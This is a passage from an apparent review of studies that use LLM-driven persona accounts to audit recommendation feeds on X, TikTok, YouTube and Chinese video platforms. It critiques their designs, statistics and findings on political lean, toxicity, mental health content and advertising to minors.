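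Even with a fixed policy, the agent's clicks can differ between accounts. If X shows the "older" account one more angry post and the agent opens the replies, X may then show it more angry posts, and τ includes the effect of those too. This is probably what a regulator would want to measure, since the birth date set off the whole sequence. But τ describes an account with a 70-year-old's birth date and a 35-year-old's behavior, and X might respond differently to the birth date of someone who also behaves like a 70-year-old.

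Morosini and colleagues argue that a steady bias in GPT-4o cancels out of the subtraction, because every replica shares it.

### Fourteen personas and four profiles

The researchers drew the personas at random from US population figures. They weighted each age group by how many of its members use Twitter, and picked large cities more often than small ones. Each persona's education depended on age, gender and race, and its political type on age and gender. For example, one persona is a Black woman under 30 from Tennessee with a bachelor's degree, in the "Outsider Left" group, and another is a Hispanic man aged 30 to 49 from Nevada, a "Faith and Flag Conservative".

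| Pew political group | Side | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider Left | Left | 4 |
| Progressive Left | Left | 2 |
| Establishment Liberals | Left | 1 |
| Democratic Mainstays | Left | 1 |
| Ambivalent Right | Right | 3 |
| Committed Conservatives | Right | 1 |
| Populist Right | Right | 1 |
| Faith and Flag Conservatives | Right | 1 |

With only 14 draws, chance strongly affected the mix of personas. The Outsider Left make up 10% of the American public but 29% of the personas. Pew describes them as people who vote Democratic without much liking the party. The Ambivalent Right, who account for half of the right-leaning personas, more often feel cold than warm towards Donald Trump. No persona comes from the "Stressed Sideliners", the 15% of adults who are generally disconnected from politics.

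Each persona was to have 80 accounts, 20 in each of four conditions:

| Condition | What X could see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A profile that matches the persona | – |
| Location | An internet address in another state | Louisiana becomes New York |
| Age | A birth date in another age bracket | 18–29 becomes 65 or over |
| Gender | A display name that suggests another gender | A woman's name becomes a man's |

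X asks for a birth date at registration, but it would have to guess gender from the name. Outsiders cannot check whether it does. If changing the name has no effect, X may treat men and women alike, or it may not have guessed gender at all.

One persona was located in California in both the baseline and the location condition. The researchers assigned internet addresses by state, so X should not have been able to detect a change. This condition could serve as an accidental placebo test, because any difference between its replicas and the baseline ones should be due to chance.

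Of the 1,120 planned accounts, 826 ran, producing 9,733 account-days. X's verification stopped 61 of the 280 baseline accounts and 89 of the 280 location accounts. Morosini and colleagues reason that such failures only reduce precision, because replicas of a persona are interchangeable. That holds if the failures were random. If X treats certain internet addresses as suspicious, the accounts that passed verification could also have received different feeds from those the blocked accounts would have received. With four conditions to compare, though, the gap between 61 and 89 could be due to chance.

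### Browsing both feeds

Before its first session, each agent looked at X's page of suggested accounts and chose which ones to follow. From Election Day, 5 November 2024, until 28 November, each agent was scheduled to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes each time. Four of the daily sessions used the algorithmic feed and four used the chronological one, at random times.

Every account saw both feeds, so the researchers could compare the two feeds within each account. If a persona happened to follow unusually angry people, their posts could appear in both of its feeds.

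The accounts logged about 25 posts a day on average, or perhaps 12 or 13 per feed. At the average rate of 3.9% toxic posts, a chronological feed that short would contain no toxic posts on about 60% of days. One day of data from one account therefore shows very little, and the findings depend on averaging thousands of such days.

The chronological feed is also a weak baseline, because the agents had picked nearly all the accounts they followed from X's own suggestions. If those suggestions lean to one side, the chronological feed will too, and comparing the feeds will not detect that part of X's influence.

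### What the algorithmic feed added

The next table gives the amplification ratio for six kinds of content. The last column shows each kind's share of the algorithmic feed, which is its share of the chronological feed multiplied by the ratio. For toxic posts, this is 3.9% × 1.392, or about 5.4%.

| Content | Share of chronological feed | Amplification ratio | 95% interval | Share of algorithmic feed |
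|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% | 43.4% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% | 18.4% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% | 6.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% | 5.4% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% | 18.5% |
| From high-reach authors | 64.5% | +3.4% | −6.1% to +16.7% | 66.7% |

A post counted as toxic if Detoxify, an open-source classifier of abusive language, scored it above 0.5. A post counted as polarizing if it set social groups against each other in a moral conflict, for example by blaming one of them. High-reach authors were those with more followers than the sample's median.

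Toxic posts have the largest ratio, but the algorithmic feed added only about 1.5 of them per 100 posts, compared with 5.4 political posts and 4.5 polarizing ones. Right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by 2.3 to 1 in the chronological feed and by 3 to 1 in the algorithmic one.

The imbalance in the chronological feed is odd, because eight of the 14 personas lean left. X may have suggested mostly conservative accounts, or conservatives may have posted more in the weeks after Trump won, but there is no way to tell from the audit which explanation is right.

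The intervals come from a method called the bootstrap. Replicas of one persona behave alike, so 80 of them provide much less evidence than 80 unrelated users would. The researchers therefore drew 14 personas at random from the original 14, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratio. They did this many times, and each interval covers the middle 95% of these ratios. The interval for toxic posts is wide because the ratio varied a lot between personas.

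#### Ranking or a wider pool of posts

The algorithmic feed can also contain more right-leaning posts without ranking them any higher, because it includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Ye and colleagues audited X in the same month and found that posts from unfollowed accounts made up between 56% and 62% of the feeds of accounts that followed somebody.

Suppose the figure was 60% for the agents too, and that the other 40% had the same share of right-leaning posts as the chronological feed. The share x among posts from unfollowed accounts would then have to be:

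0.4 × 14.9% + 0.6 × x = 18.4%, so x ≈ 21%

If about 21% of the posts available from unfollowed accounts were right-leaning, X could have produced the whole effect by picking among them without regard to politics. Nobody outside the company knows the true figure. Morosini and colleagues say that their ratio captures the full change from switching feeds, which is what matters to a user choosing between them. The ratio is much weaker evidence that X's ranking favours the right.

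Some of the extra toxicity could come from arguments in the replies to posts, if the shares include replies. When an agent chose to read a post's replies, the software processed up to five of them the same way as posts in the feed.

#### The first day and the following weeks

On their first day, accounts saw 21.7% fewer left-leaning posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Over the whole first week, the gap was only 6.2% and no longer statistically significant. The ratio for polarizing posts fell from 48.4% to 32.8%. X seems to have started with a default feed and adjusted it as it gathered information about the accounts. The ratio for toxic posts, however, stayed at about 40% throughout.

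Morosini and colleagues also use these figures to check whether browsing one feed affected the other. If it did, the two feeds should have grown more alike and the ratios should have kept shrinking. The ratios were almost the same after two weeks as over the full period. But both figures are cumulative, and half of the accounts were active for 12 days or fewer, so the two could hardly have differed. Comparing the first week with the second week alone would be a better check.

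### Left-leaning and right-leaning personas

The averages hide large differences between the two political sides. In the next table, brackets show the 95% intervals.

| Content | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +18.1% (+13.1 to +24.5) | +8.7% (+2.1 to +17.8) |
| Right-leaning | +22.3% (+11.5 to +34.2) | +24.5% (+16.2 to +37.2) |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (−10.9 to +8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |
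| Toxic | +80.3% (+50.4 to +109.7) | −4.0% (−16.7 to +12.0) |
| Polarizing | +36.9% (+26.6 to +46.6) | +25.8% (+14.7 to +43.1) |
| From high-reach authors | −11.0% (−12.8 to −9.0) | +38.4% (+30.3 to +46.8) |

The algorithmic feed was 80% more toxic than the chronological one for left-leaning personas, while toxicity did not change significantly for right-leaning personas. The two groups also differed significantly on left-leaning posts and posts from high-reach authors, but not on polarizing posts.

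Morosini and colleagues give the chronological shares only for all accounts together, but a reader can estimate them for each side. Let L be the toxic share of the chronological feed for left-leaning personas and R the share for right-leaning ones. If the accounts were split 8 to 6, like the personas, then:

(8 × L + 6 × R) ÷ 14 = 3.9%

(8 × 1.803 × L + 6 × 0.960 × R) ÷ 14 = 5.43%

Solving these gives L ≈ 3.5% and R ≈ 4.4%. The same method works for two of the other rows:

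| Content | Left-leaning personas: chronological → algorithmic | Right-leaning personas: chronological → algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.5% → 6.3% | 4.4% → 4.3% |
| Left-leaning | 7.9% → 7.8% | 4.6% → 3.8% |
| From high-reach authors | 80% → 71% | 44% → 61% |

These figures are rough, but they affect how some of the results can be interpreted. The toxicity finding holds up well. Left-leaning personas started with the less toxic feed and ended with the more toxic one, with nearly three extra toxic posts per 100.

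Left-leaning agents had apparently chosen to follow mostly high-reach authors, and right-leaning agents had chosen smaller accounts. The algorithmic feed moved the share of high-reach authors towards the middle for both sides. Expressed as ratios, this result looks like two opposite policies, because the share fell for left-leaning agents and rose for right-leaning ones.

Morosini and colleagues describe right-leaning users as living in an "asymmetric echo chamber" because the algorithm suppresses left-leaning posts for them but does not suppress right-leaning posts for left-leaning users. By these estimates, the suppression removes fewer than one post in 100. The right-leaning agents' chronological feeds already contained few left-leaning posts, though that depends on whom the agents followed.

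They also note that right-leaning posts rose by a similar percentage on both sides, and suggest that X boosted such posts for everyone instead of matching them to each user's politics. The ratios alone can't establish that. Suppose right-leaning posts made up 10% of the chronological feed on the left and 20% on the right. Increases of 22.3% and 24.5% would then add about 2 right-leaning posts per 100 on the left and 5 on the right, more than twice as many. The two ratios are too close for the method above to recover the real shares.

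The study compares only eight left-leaning personas with six right-leaning ones, and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few. The researchers also did not assign politics at random across otherwise identical personas. Five of the six right-leaning personas are men, compared with three of the eight left-leaning ones, and the two sides followed different accounts. The toxicity gap is large enough that I expect some of it would remain in a larger sample, but something other than politics could be causing it.

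### Changing the birth date, the name or the location

The tests of platform-visible signals use the algorithmic lift, calculated for each account on each day. The first set pools all the personas in one regression, a formula that splits the lift into separate contributions:

lift = day + persona + β₁ × location + β₂ × age + β₃ × gender + controls + error

The day term accounts for events that affected everyone, such as the election result. The persona term accounts for lasting differences between personas. Age is +1 if the account's birth date makes it older than its persona, −1 if younger, and 0 if the ages match. Location is coded the same way, by whether the new state has a larger or smaller share of people in urban areas. Gender is 1 for a man's name and 0 for a woman's. The controls are the hours when the account was active and how long it had existed.

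With three signals and six kinds of content, there are 18 effects to test. Two had p-values below 0.05:

- An older birth date raised the lift for toxic posts by 0.80 percentage points (p = 0.031).
- A more urban state lowered the lift for polarizing posts by 1.60 points (p = 0.024).

If none of the 18 tested effects existed, about one test would still be expected to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Morosini and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values and sets stricter limits for the smallest ones. Here the smallest would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.003, and the second smallest below about 0.006. Both are well above these limits, so no pooled effect remains significant after the correction.

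The signals may still have an effect. The interval for a more urban location runs from −3.86 to +0.46 points for political posts. The algorithmic feed added only about 5.4 points of political posts, so an effect more than half that size would still fit the data. The formula also treats a change in age from 18–29 to 30–49 as equal to a change from 18–29 to 65 or over, which could obscure a real response to old age.

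#### Effects that differ between personas

Pooling personas hides effects that point in opposite directions. If an older birth date raises the share of toxic posts by three points for one persona and lowers it by three for another, the average effect is zero even though X responded to the birth date in both cases. Morosini and colleagues therefore estimated each effect separately for each persona, which gave 252 estimates across 14 personas, three signals and six kinds of content.

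Of these, 26 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Seven of the 26 concern left-leaning posts. Nobody can tell which of the 26 are real effects, and the researchers warn against interpreting any of them on its own.

The audit relies more on joint tests. For each kind of content, a joint test measures how likely the 42 estimates would be, taken together, if every true effect were zero. The tests rejected the hypothesis of zero effects for all six kinds, with p-values from below 0.001 for left-leaning posts to 0.022 for polarizing ones, and all six results remain significant after correction. Since the pooled averages are close to zero, these results suggest that X's response to these signals depends on the rest of the account's behaviour. If so, an audit that reports only averages could miss discrimination against a particular group.

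These results call for caution because each estimate compares about 15 accounts with about 15 others, and standard joint tests tend to reject the null hypothesis too often when groups are that small. All three conditions for a persona also share one set of baseline accounts, so a few unusual baseline feeds can make all three effects look real. The six tests are not independent confirmations either, because a single post can be political, right-leaning, polarizing and toxic.

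Morosini and colleagues could settle part of this with data they already have. Because they assigned the conditions at random within each persona, they could shuffle the condition labels within each persona thousands of times and count how often the joint test gives a result as extreme as the real one. To confirm a particular effect, they would need new accounts, with the persona and signal chosen in advance. They call this part of their analysis exploratory.

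### New accounts in an election month

The audit used only new accounts, for which age and location probably matter most. A birth date therefore likely affects established users less than the audit measured. The amplification ratios for established users could be higher or lower, because years of likes and follows would change both feeds.

The audit took place in November 2024, when American politics dominated X, and 38% of posts in the agents' chronological feeds were political. The personas may have raised that share, since their prompts describe only basic demographics and political views. An agent with no interest in football or cooking will probably follow more politicians than a real person would.

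Adding personas would help most with the political comparison. With 1,120 accounts, the researchers could have run 140 personas with eight replicas each, which would make the comparison between left and right far more reliable. But each persona would then have only two accounts per condition, too few to detect a response to a birth date in any one persona. Comparing left and right reliably while also detecting responses in individual personas would take many more accounts, and Morosini and colleagues suggest using hundreds of personas in future work.

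X has also changed since the audit, and by November 2025 it was using Grok, its own language model, to rank both the For You feed and the Following feed, which had served as the chronological baseline. Anyone who repeats the audit will first have to make sure that the baseline feed is still chronological.

### How the results compare with other evidence from X

The closest match to the agents' results comes from real users. The volunteers of Gauthier and colleagues had 19.9% more conservative posts in their algorithmic feeds than in their chronological ones, and the agents had 23.3% more right-leaning posts. The shares of these posts in the chronological feeds were also similar, at about 14.6% for the volunteers (calculated from the 19.9% rise, which was 2.9 percentage points) and 14.9% for the agents. Such close agreement must be partly luck, because the studies took place more than a year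 apart and classified posts differently. Liberal posts were slightly more common in the volunteers' algorithmic feeds than in their chronological ones, but the agents' feeds showed no significant difference.

The finding that right-leaning posts gained on both sides also has a precedent. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed the paired feeds that Milli and colleagues collected in February 2023, by author instead of by tweet. Right-leaning authors gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning or neutral ones, whether the feed belonged to a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. The advantage seems to come more from agitating posts and interactions with Elon Musk than from political leaning itself. If the same was true in 2024, the extra toxic posts and extra right-leaning posts in the agents' feeds could partly overlap. Morosini and colleagues could check this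 by counting how many of the toxic posts were also right-leaning.

*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen et al., 2021) found a difference between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts on Twitter before Musk bought it. Bots that started by following left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre and saw more conservative content, while those that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the right.

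Other studies found that the algorithm showed left-leaning users more content from their own side. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that it increased the visibility of far-left friends' tweets by 21.8% for 51 far-left participants, although the interval was wide (5% to 43%). Ye and colleagues' left-leaning accounts were also shown more content from their own side, but the left-leaning agents were not.

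Different baselines may explain much of this disagreement. The crowdsourced audit looked only at accounts that participants already followed, so its result describes how X ranks posts from those accounts and leaves out posts from others. Ye and colleagues compared partisan accounts with balanced ones. Left-leaning accounts could easily get more left-leaning recommendations than balanced accounts and still see a smaller share of left-leaning posts in their algorithmic feed than in a chronological feed of the accounts they follow.

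The toxicity gap has less direct support. The larger mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found among Democrats comes from feeds collected only weeks before the agents started. Epstein and colleagues link the mismatch to replies, but the agents could not reply. X may still have treated left-leaning agents like the Democrats they resembled and shown them the kind of post that prompts Democrats to reply. Nobody has tested this, but an auditor could let some replicas of a left-leaning persona read replies, bar the others from reading them, and compare the toxic share of the two groups' feeds.

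## Agent audits of TikTok, YouTube and Chinese video platforms

On TikTok, a video starts playing as soon as it appears, so an account adds watch time while its model decides how to react. This matters because watching for longer personalized the feed more than liking or following did in a study by Mosnar and colleagues. The model also has more to interpret than on X, since much of a video's meaning can be in its speech and pictures.

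### Judging a video while it plays

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) measured how much images help models identify harmful videos. Native speakers in France, Italy and Sweden labelled 300 TikTok videos as harmful or not, and four models judged the same videos. The researchers measured agreement between the models and the human labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.17 with only the caption and a transcript, and 0.42 when it also received eight still frames. Uploading the whole video gave a score of 0.38 and cost about twice as much as using the frames.

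Leaving out the pictures may greatly change an audit's findings. Xue and colleagues gave GPT-4o only descriptions, and it classified fewer than 10% of the videos shown to Italian accounts as harmful. When Saffari and Pierri's Italian accounts scrolled passively, Gemini flagged 28% of the videos shown to 13-year-olds and 49% of those shown to 19-year-olds. The two audits used different models at different times, and a kappa of 0.42 is only moderate agreement, so neither gives a reliable estimate of what young Italians see. Gemini also refused to classify 1.1% of the videos, which probably removed some of the most explicit ones from the count.

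Saffari and Pierri used scripted accounts and labelled the videos afterwards, whereas a model that controls an account has to respond while each video plays. Pecher and colleagues had their accounts leave unwanted videos after one or two seconds, and stored transcripts and decisions so that other accounts could reuse them. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), every video played for about seven seconds before the account could move on.

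### Five topics on TikTok

In March 2026, Pecher and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) published an audit that used 68 TikTok accounts that appeared to belong to Americans aged 18 to 24. TikTok showed these accounts more than 80,000 different videos. The audit covered four disputed topics (flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change and US politics) and used cooking as a neutral comparison.

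Each account began with a day of training, in which it searched for phrases such as "flat earth experiments" and watched 25 videos that matched its assigned topic and side. After a day's rest, it browsed the For You feed for about an hour a day. GPT-4.1 judged each video's topic and side, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked the matches and skipped everything else. The researchers divided the accounts into three groups:

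| Accounts | Trained on | Watched and liked while browsing | Days of browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Cooking and one side of a disputed topic | Both | 15 |
| 32 | One side of a disputed topic | That side and cooking | 15 |
| 4 | Both sides of US politics | Both sides | 9 |

They looked for three kinds of "drift", or gradual change in the feed:

- **Preference-aligned drift** is a change in the share of videos that match the account's interests, including cooking.
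- **Polarisation-topic drift** is a change in the balance between the disputed topic and cooking.
- **Polarisation-stance drift** is a change in the balance between the two sides of the disputed topic.

For the accounts trained on both cooking and a disputed topic, the share of matching videos quickly rose to about 70%. Nearly all of these were cooking videos. After three days, the researchers trained the accounts on 25 more videos about the disputed topic, but this had little effect.

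The feeds of accounts trained only on a disputed topic varied greatly by topic. The table shows how many relevant videos the eight accounts for each topic encountered in total and, as a rough measure of the topic's popularity, how many TikTok videos use its ten most common hashtags.

| Topic | Videos with its main hashtags | Videos shown to the eight accounts |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 31.1 million | 5,117 |
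| Flat earth | 0.6 million | 735 |
| Vaccines | 22.3 million | 126 |
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 6 |

The paper's appendix gives lower counts, such as 3,010 for US politics, without explaining the difference, but the order of the topics is the same.

Political videos soon filled 60% to 80% of the feeds of accounts interested in politics, and cooking videos never outnumbered them. In the feeds of the flat-earth accounts, cooking videos outnumbered flat-earth videos after about five days. Popularity alone cannot explain these differences, because vaccine hashtags are nearly 40 times as common as flat-earth ones, yet the vaccine accounts saw far fewer videos on their topic than the flat-earth accounts did.

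Pecher and colleagues describe a "neutralising" effect on topics prone to misinformation. Even the half of the climate accounts that wanted mainstream climate science hardly saw any. The researchers also note that TikTok often returns no results for climate searches, so its moderation may be restricting the whole subject, not just false claims.

The rule for liking videos also favoured cooking, because accounts liked every cooking video but only one side of a disputed topic. If TikTok showed an account ten cooking videos and ten vaccine videos, five from each side, the account would like all ten cooking videos but only five vaccine videos. A recommender that treated both subjects alike would then show more cooking. This can't be the whole explanation, because political accounts followed the same rule and kept getting political videos. Researchers could measure the rule's effect by running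 accounts that like only half of the cooking videos.

Likes may have had no effect, because the accounts used TikTok's website, which Mosnar and colleagues suspect does not register likes properly. If so, the accounts influenced the feed mainly by watching some videos to the end and skipping others almost immediately.

### A different result on US politics

Accounts that favored one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side. Pecher and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of matching videos shown to right-leaning and left-leaning accounts (p = 0.94).

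The four accounts set up to seek videos from both sides received mostly left-leaning ones. Their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (all political videos lean left) to 1 (all lean right). If the score is the right-leaning count minus the left-leaning count, divided by their sum, the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90%.

Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite on TikTok in 2024, when Democratic accounts saw more hostile content than Republican ones. One possible reason for the difference is that their accounts showed no preference after training. Pecher and colleagues' one-sided accounts kept engaging with their own side's videos and skipping the other side's, which could have hidden any default preference for one party in the recommendations.

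That cannot explain why the four mixed accounts, which rewarded both sides, got left-leaning feeds, but the date might. Most of the opposing videos in the 2024 audit attacked Democrats, who then held the presidency, and the mixed accounts ran in January 2026, when Donald Trump was president. Both results would fit a platform where attacks on whoever is in power are popular. Pecher and colleagues also suggest that events in the United States may have affected their result.

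The audits also defined the two sides differently. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their accounts on partisan channels and used models to label which party each video supported or attacked. Pecher and colleagues trained theirs with searches about Trump, such as "Donald Trump achievements" and "Donald Trump controversies". Their prompt defined right-leaning videos as anything related to Trump, Republicans or conservatives, and left-leaning videos as anything about Biden, Harris, Democrats or liberals. A video that attacks Trump without mentioning Democrats fits the right-leaning definition better, although it should count as left-leaning. GPT-4.1 labelled the side correctly in 94% of the political test videos, so it usually seems to have applied the definitions as the researchers intended.

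The audit used only four mixed accounts over nine days, so it cannot show whether TikTok's preferences have changed since 2024. Researchers would have to run accounts with both behaviour policies at the same time to find out.

### Searching for help and searching in distress

Jamie and colleagues tested whether TikTok responds differently to people who express distress than to people who look for help. In the first week of January 2026, they ran 30 new accounts. Half searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day.

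GPT-4o-mini decided whether each video was about mental health, and a fixed rule determined how long the account watched it. "Engaged" accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than the minimum of about seven seconds, while "avoidant" accounts spent the extra time on all other videos instead. "Passive" accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. None of the accounts liked or followed anything, so the differences between their feeds had to come from the searches, watch time or chance.

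Mental health videos made up about 45% of the feeds of engaged accounts, compared with 16% to 20% for passive accounts and 11% to 13% for avoidant accounts. The wording of the search had little effect on these shares but did affect the kind of video shown. Engaged accounts that had searched for help saw more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those whose searches had expressed distress saw more potentially harmful ones.

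Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect even if the user then avoids the subject. The audit cannot establish this, because every account made a search. Some mental health videos would probably appear in any new American feed, and measuring how many would require accounts that had searched for something else. The avoidant accounts also watched the videos for seven seconds, which may well count as interest when a video is short.

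The finding about harmful content depends on unreliable labels. On a sample of 100 videos, the model that assigned them had an F1 score of 65% for detecting potentially harmful videos (F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms). The category also includes "toxic positivity" and self-diagnosis, which together accounted for more of the potentially harmful videos than suicide and self-harm did. A feed can fill up with videos about mental health without becoming more extreme, which could be why *ClipMind*, an earlier audit that used AI models to analyse TikTok feeds, found no rabbit holes of extreme content for accounts interested in war or mental health.

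### Advertising shown to minors

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a user's interests. In December 2025, largely the same Kempelen Institute team that ran the audit of five topics tested whether TikTok complied (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026, *The DSA's Blind Spot*). The team set up four pairs of accounts in Germany. Each pair had one account for a user aged 16 or 17 and one for a user aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics).

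As in the audit of disputed topics, a model judged the videos and a script chose the actions. GPT-4.1 used each video's title and description to decide whether it matched the account's interest. KInIT reports that the researchers left out speech transcripts because including them did not improve accuracy in this audit. The script made the account watch, like and bookmark every match and skip everything else. The design did not imitate how a teenager would react to a video, so the audit compares declared ages rather than behaviour.

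After the ten days of browsing, a second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, examined three frames from each video and sorted the advertisements into three types. Formal ads are those that advertisers pay TikTok to show. Disclosed ads are promotions by a brand or influencer that carry TikTok's label for commercial content. Undisclosed ads are similar promotions without the label.

The researchers had to drop the pair of politics accounts because both feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics, which the model often misjudged and the human checkers also found hard to label. The other six accounts were shown 7,095 videos, and the model classified 1,346 of them as advertising.

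To measure personalization, Solarova and colleagues calculated:

**Profiling effect** = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests

For example, 136 of the 148 disclosed and undisclosed ads (91.9%) shown to the minor interested in beauty were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (5.6%) for the other two minors. The profiling effect is therefore 86.3 percentage points. In the next table, "creator ads" means disclosed and undisclosed ads together.

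| Account | Formal ads | Profiling effect, formal ads | Creator ads | Profiling effect, creator ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | −24 | 148 | +86 |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | +16 | 240 | +60 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | – | 45 | +84 |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | +10 | 233 | +67 |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | +33 | 44 | +93 |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | +14 | 93 | +87 |

The three minors saw 28 formal ads in total, compared with 515 for the adults. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban. The numbers are consistent with that, but 28 ads are too few to rule out profiling. The minor interested in gaming saw 7 formal ads, 3 of them about gaming, compared with 2 of 21 for the other minors. This difference is significant in the paper's statistical test, although the researchers warn against relying on such small numbers. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better,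 gives a p-value of about 0.08.

The profiling effects for creator ads are much larger, but the accounts' behaviour would produce large effects anyway. An unlabelled promotion for mascara is also a beauty video, and the beauty accounts liked every beauty video they saw. A comparison with ordinary videos is missing. If 90% of the non-advertising videos in the feed were also about beauty, TikTok would be treating promotions like any other content. That would weaken any claim that TikTok singles out minors for advertising, but not the researchers' legal argument that the ban lets promotions reach minors through a personalized feed.

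Solarova and colleagues report that the effects for creator ads shown to minors were five to eight times as large as those for formal ads shown to adults. This comparison varies both the user's age and the type of ad. For creator ads alone, the effects were 84 to 93 points for minors and 60 to 87 for adults. The study used one account for each combination of age and interest, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

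### Three personas on YouTube

The TikTok audits used models to recognize relevant videos. On YouTube, Timmers and colleagues used their TRACE system to let a model choose what to watch next. They ran 300 agents, 100 each with pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian and neutral personas. All the agents first watched the same 15 videos, five from each position, and then chose 50 more from YouTube's recommendations.

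At each step, the researchers gave every recommended video a score s of −1 if it was pro-Israel, 0 if it was neutral or unrelated, and 1 if it was pro-Palestinian. They then took an average in which videos near the top of the list had a larger weight w:

**Lean** = sum of (w × s) ÷ sum of w

The paper does not specify the weights. If they were 1, ½ and ⅓, a list with a pro-Palestinian video first, an unrelated one second and a pro-Israel one third would score (1 + 0 − ⅓) ÷ (1 + ½ + ⅓), or about 0.36. The same videos in reverse order would score about −0.36.

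The average scores seemed to start on the pro-Palestinian side and then move towards each persona's own position. Timmers and colleagues say they ran the experiment to demonstrate the method, not to draw conclusions about political bias. Their caution is justified by the design, because the initial lean could come from the videos available on YouTube at the time or from the order of the 15 opening videos. Order could have an effect because Chandio and colleagues found that the last video watched can matter most.

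The later movement is consistent with YouTube responding to what an agent watches, but the trial cannot separate this response from other changes over the 50 steps. TRACE's random mode could have provided a baseline, but the trial's reported results cover only the three personas. The neutral persona cannot serve as a baseline because only 65% of its choices were neutral.

### Two real users on three Chinese platforms

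Zhao and colleagues audited Bilibili, Kuaishou and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, with agents that imitate only two real people, so the results cannot represent the platforms' users in general. The agents' predicted viewing times were also often far from those people's actual viewing times.

On Bilibili, the researchers gave the agents new accounts and counted how many video categories appeared in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 videos, the count had fallen by 20% for the agent based on the first person and by 40% for the agent based on the second. Some narrowing is almost inevitable, because a recommender with no data on a user has to start with many subjects. The researchers could have measured how much of the fall came from the agents' preferences by adding an account that watched every video for the same length of time.

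The researchers also tested how readily each platform responds when a user's behaviour changes. An agent first watched 400 videos in its usual way. It then watched 400 more with its preferences reversed, so a video that it would normally have watched for longer than 90% of the others now got less time than 90% of them. If P is the mix of categories before the reversal, P′ is the mix after it and M is the average of the two, then:

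**Escape potential** = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which AuditAgent also uses to test opt-outs, but here the logarithms are base 2. Escape potential is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no category. Unlike AuditAgent's measure, it stays finite when a category disappears, because M includes every category in either mix. If a feed went from 60% comedy and 40% music to 20% comedy and 80% music, its escape potential would be about 0.12.

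| Agent based on | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Second person | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Bilibili had the highest score for both people. For the first person, general comedy fell from 17.5% of Bilibili's recommendations to 6.25% after the reversal, and two categories of musical performance rose to a combined 18.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Douyin responded so little to the second person because that person tended to watch videos either very briefly or for a long time, but two people are too few to test this explanation.

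Chance contributes to every score. With 400 videos spread evenly over 100 categories, two lists drawn from the same mix would score nearly 0.1 on average. The real categories were not equally common, so the figure for these platforms will differ, but Douyin's 0.11 may reflect hardly any response. New uploads would also change the mix over time. Zhao and colleagues could correct for both by copying each account at the reversal and letting the copy continue as before. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes an audit of TikTok's feed controls that duplicates accounts in this way.

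The measure also does not show whether a feed has become narrower or broader. A feed that goes from mostly comedy to mostly music scores high even if it is just as narrow as before.

### Why the results cannot be pooled

These audits all study how a video feed responds to behaviour, but they differ in what the model decided, how the account behaved and what the researchers counted.

| Audit | What the model decided | What the account did | What the researchers measured |
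|---|---|---|---|
| Pecher and colleagues, TikTok | Topic and side of each video | Watched, liked and bookmarked matches | Share of videos by topic and side |
| Jamie and colleagues, TikTok | Whether a video was about mental health | Varied its watch time | Share of videos about mental health |
| Solarova and colleagues, TikTok | Whether a video matched an interest | Watched, liked and bookmarked matches | Share of ads that matched the interest |
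| Timmers and colleagues, YouTube | Which video to watch next | Opened the chosen video | Political lean of the recommendations |
| Zhao and colleagues, Chinese platforms | How to react and how long to watch | Mainly varied its watch time | Number and mix of categories |

These choices can make even two audits of the same platform seem to conflict. In Jamie and colleagues' audit, 45% of the videos TikTok showed to engaged accounts were about mental health. In Pecher and colleagues' audit, TikTok showed the climate accounts almost nothing about climate change. TikTok may treat the two subjects differently, or cooking videos may have crowded out climate videos, since the climate accounts engaged with both. The mental health accounts had no second interest.

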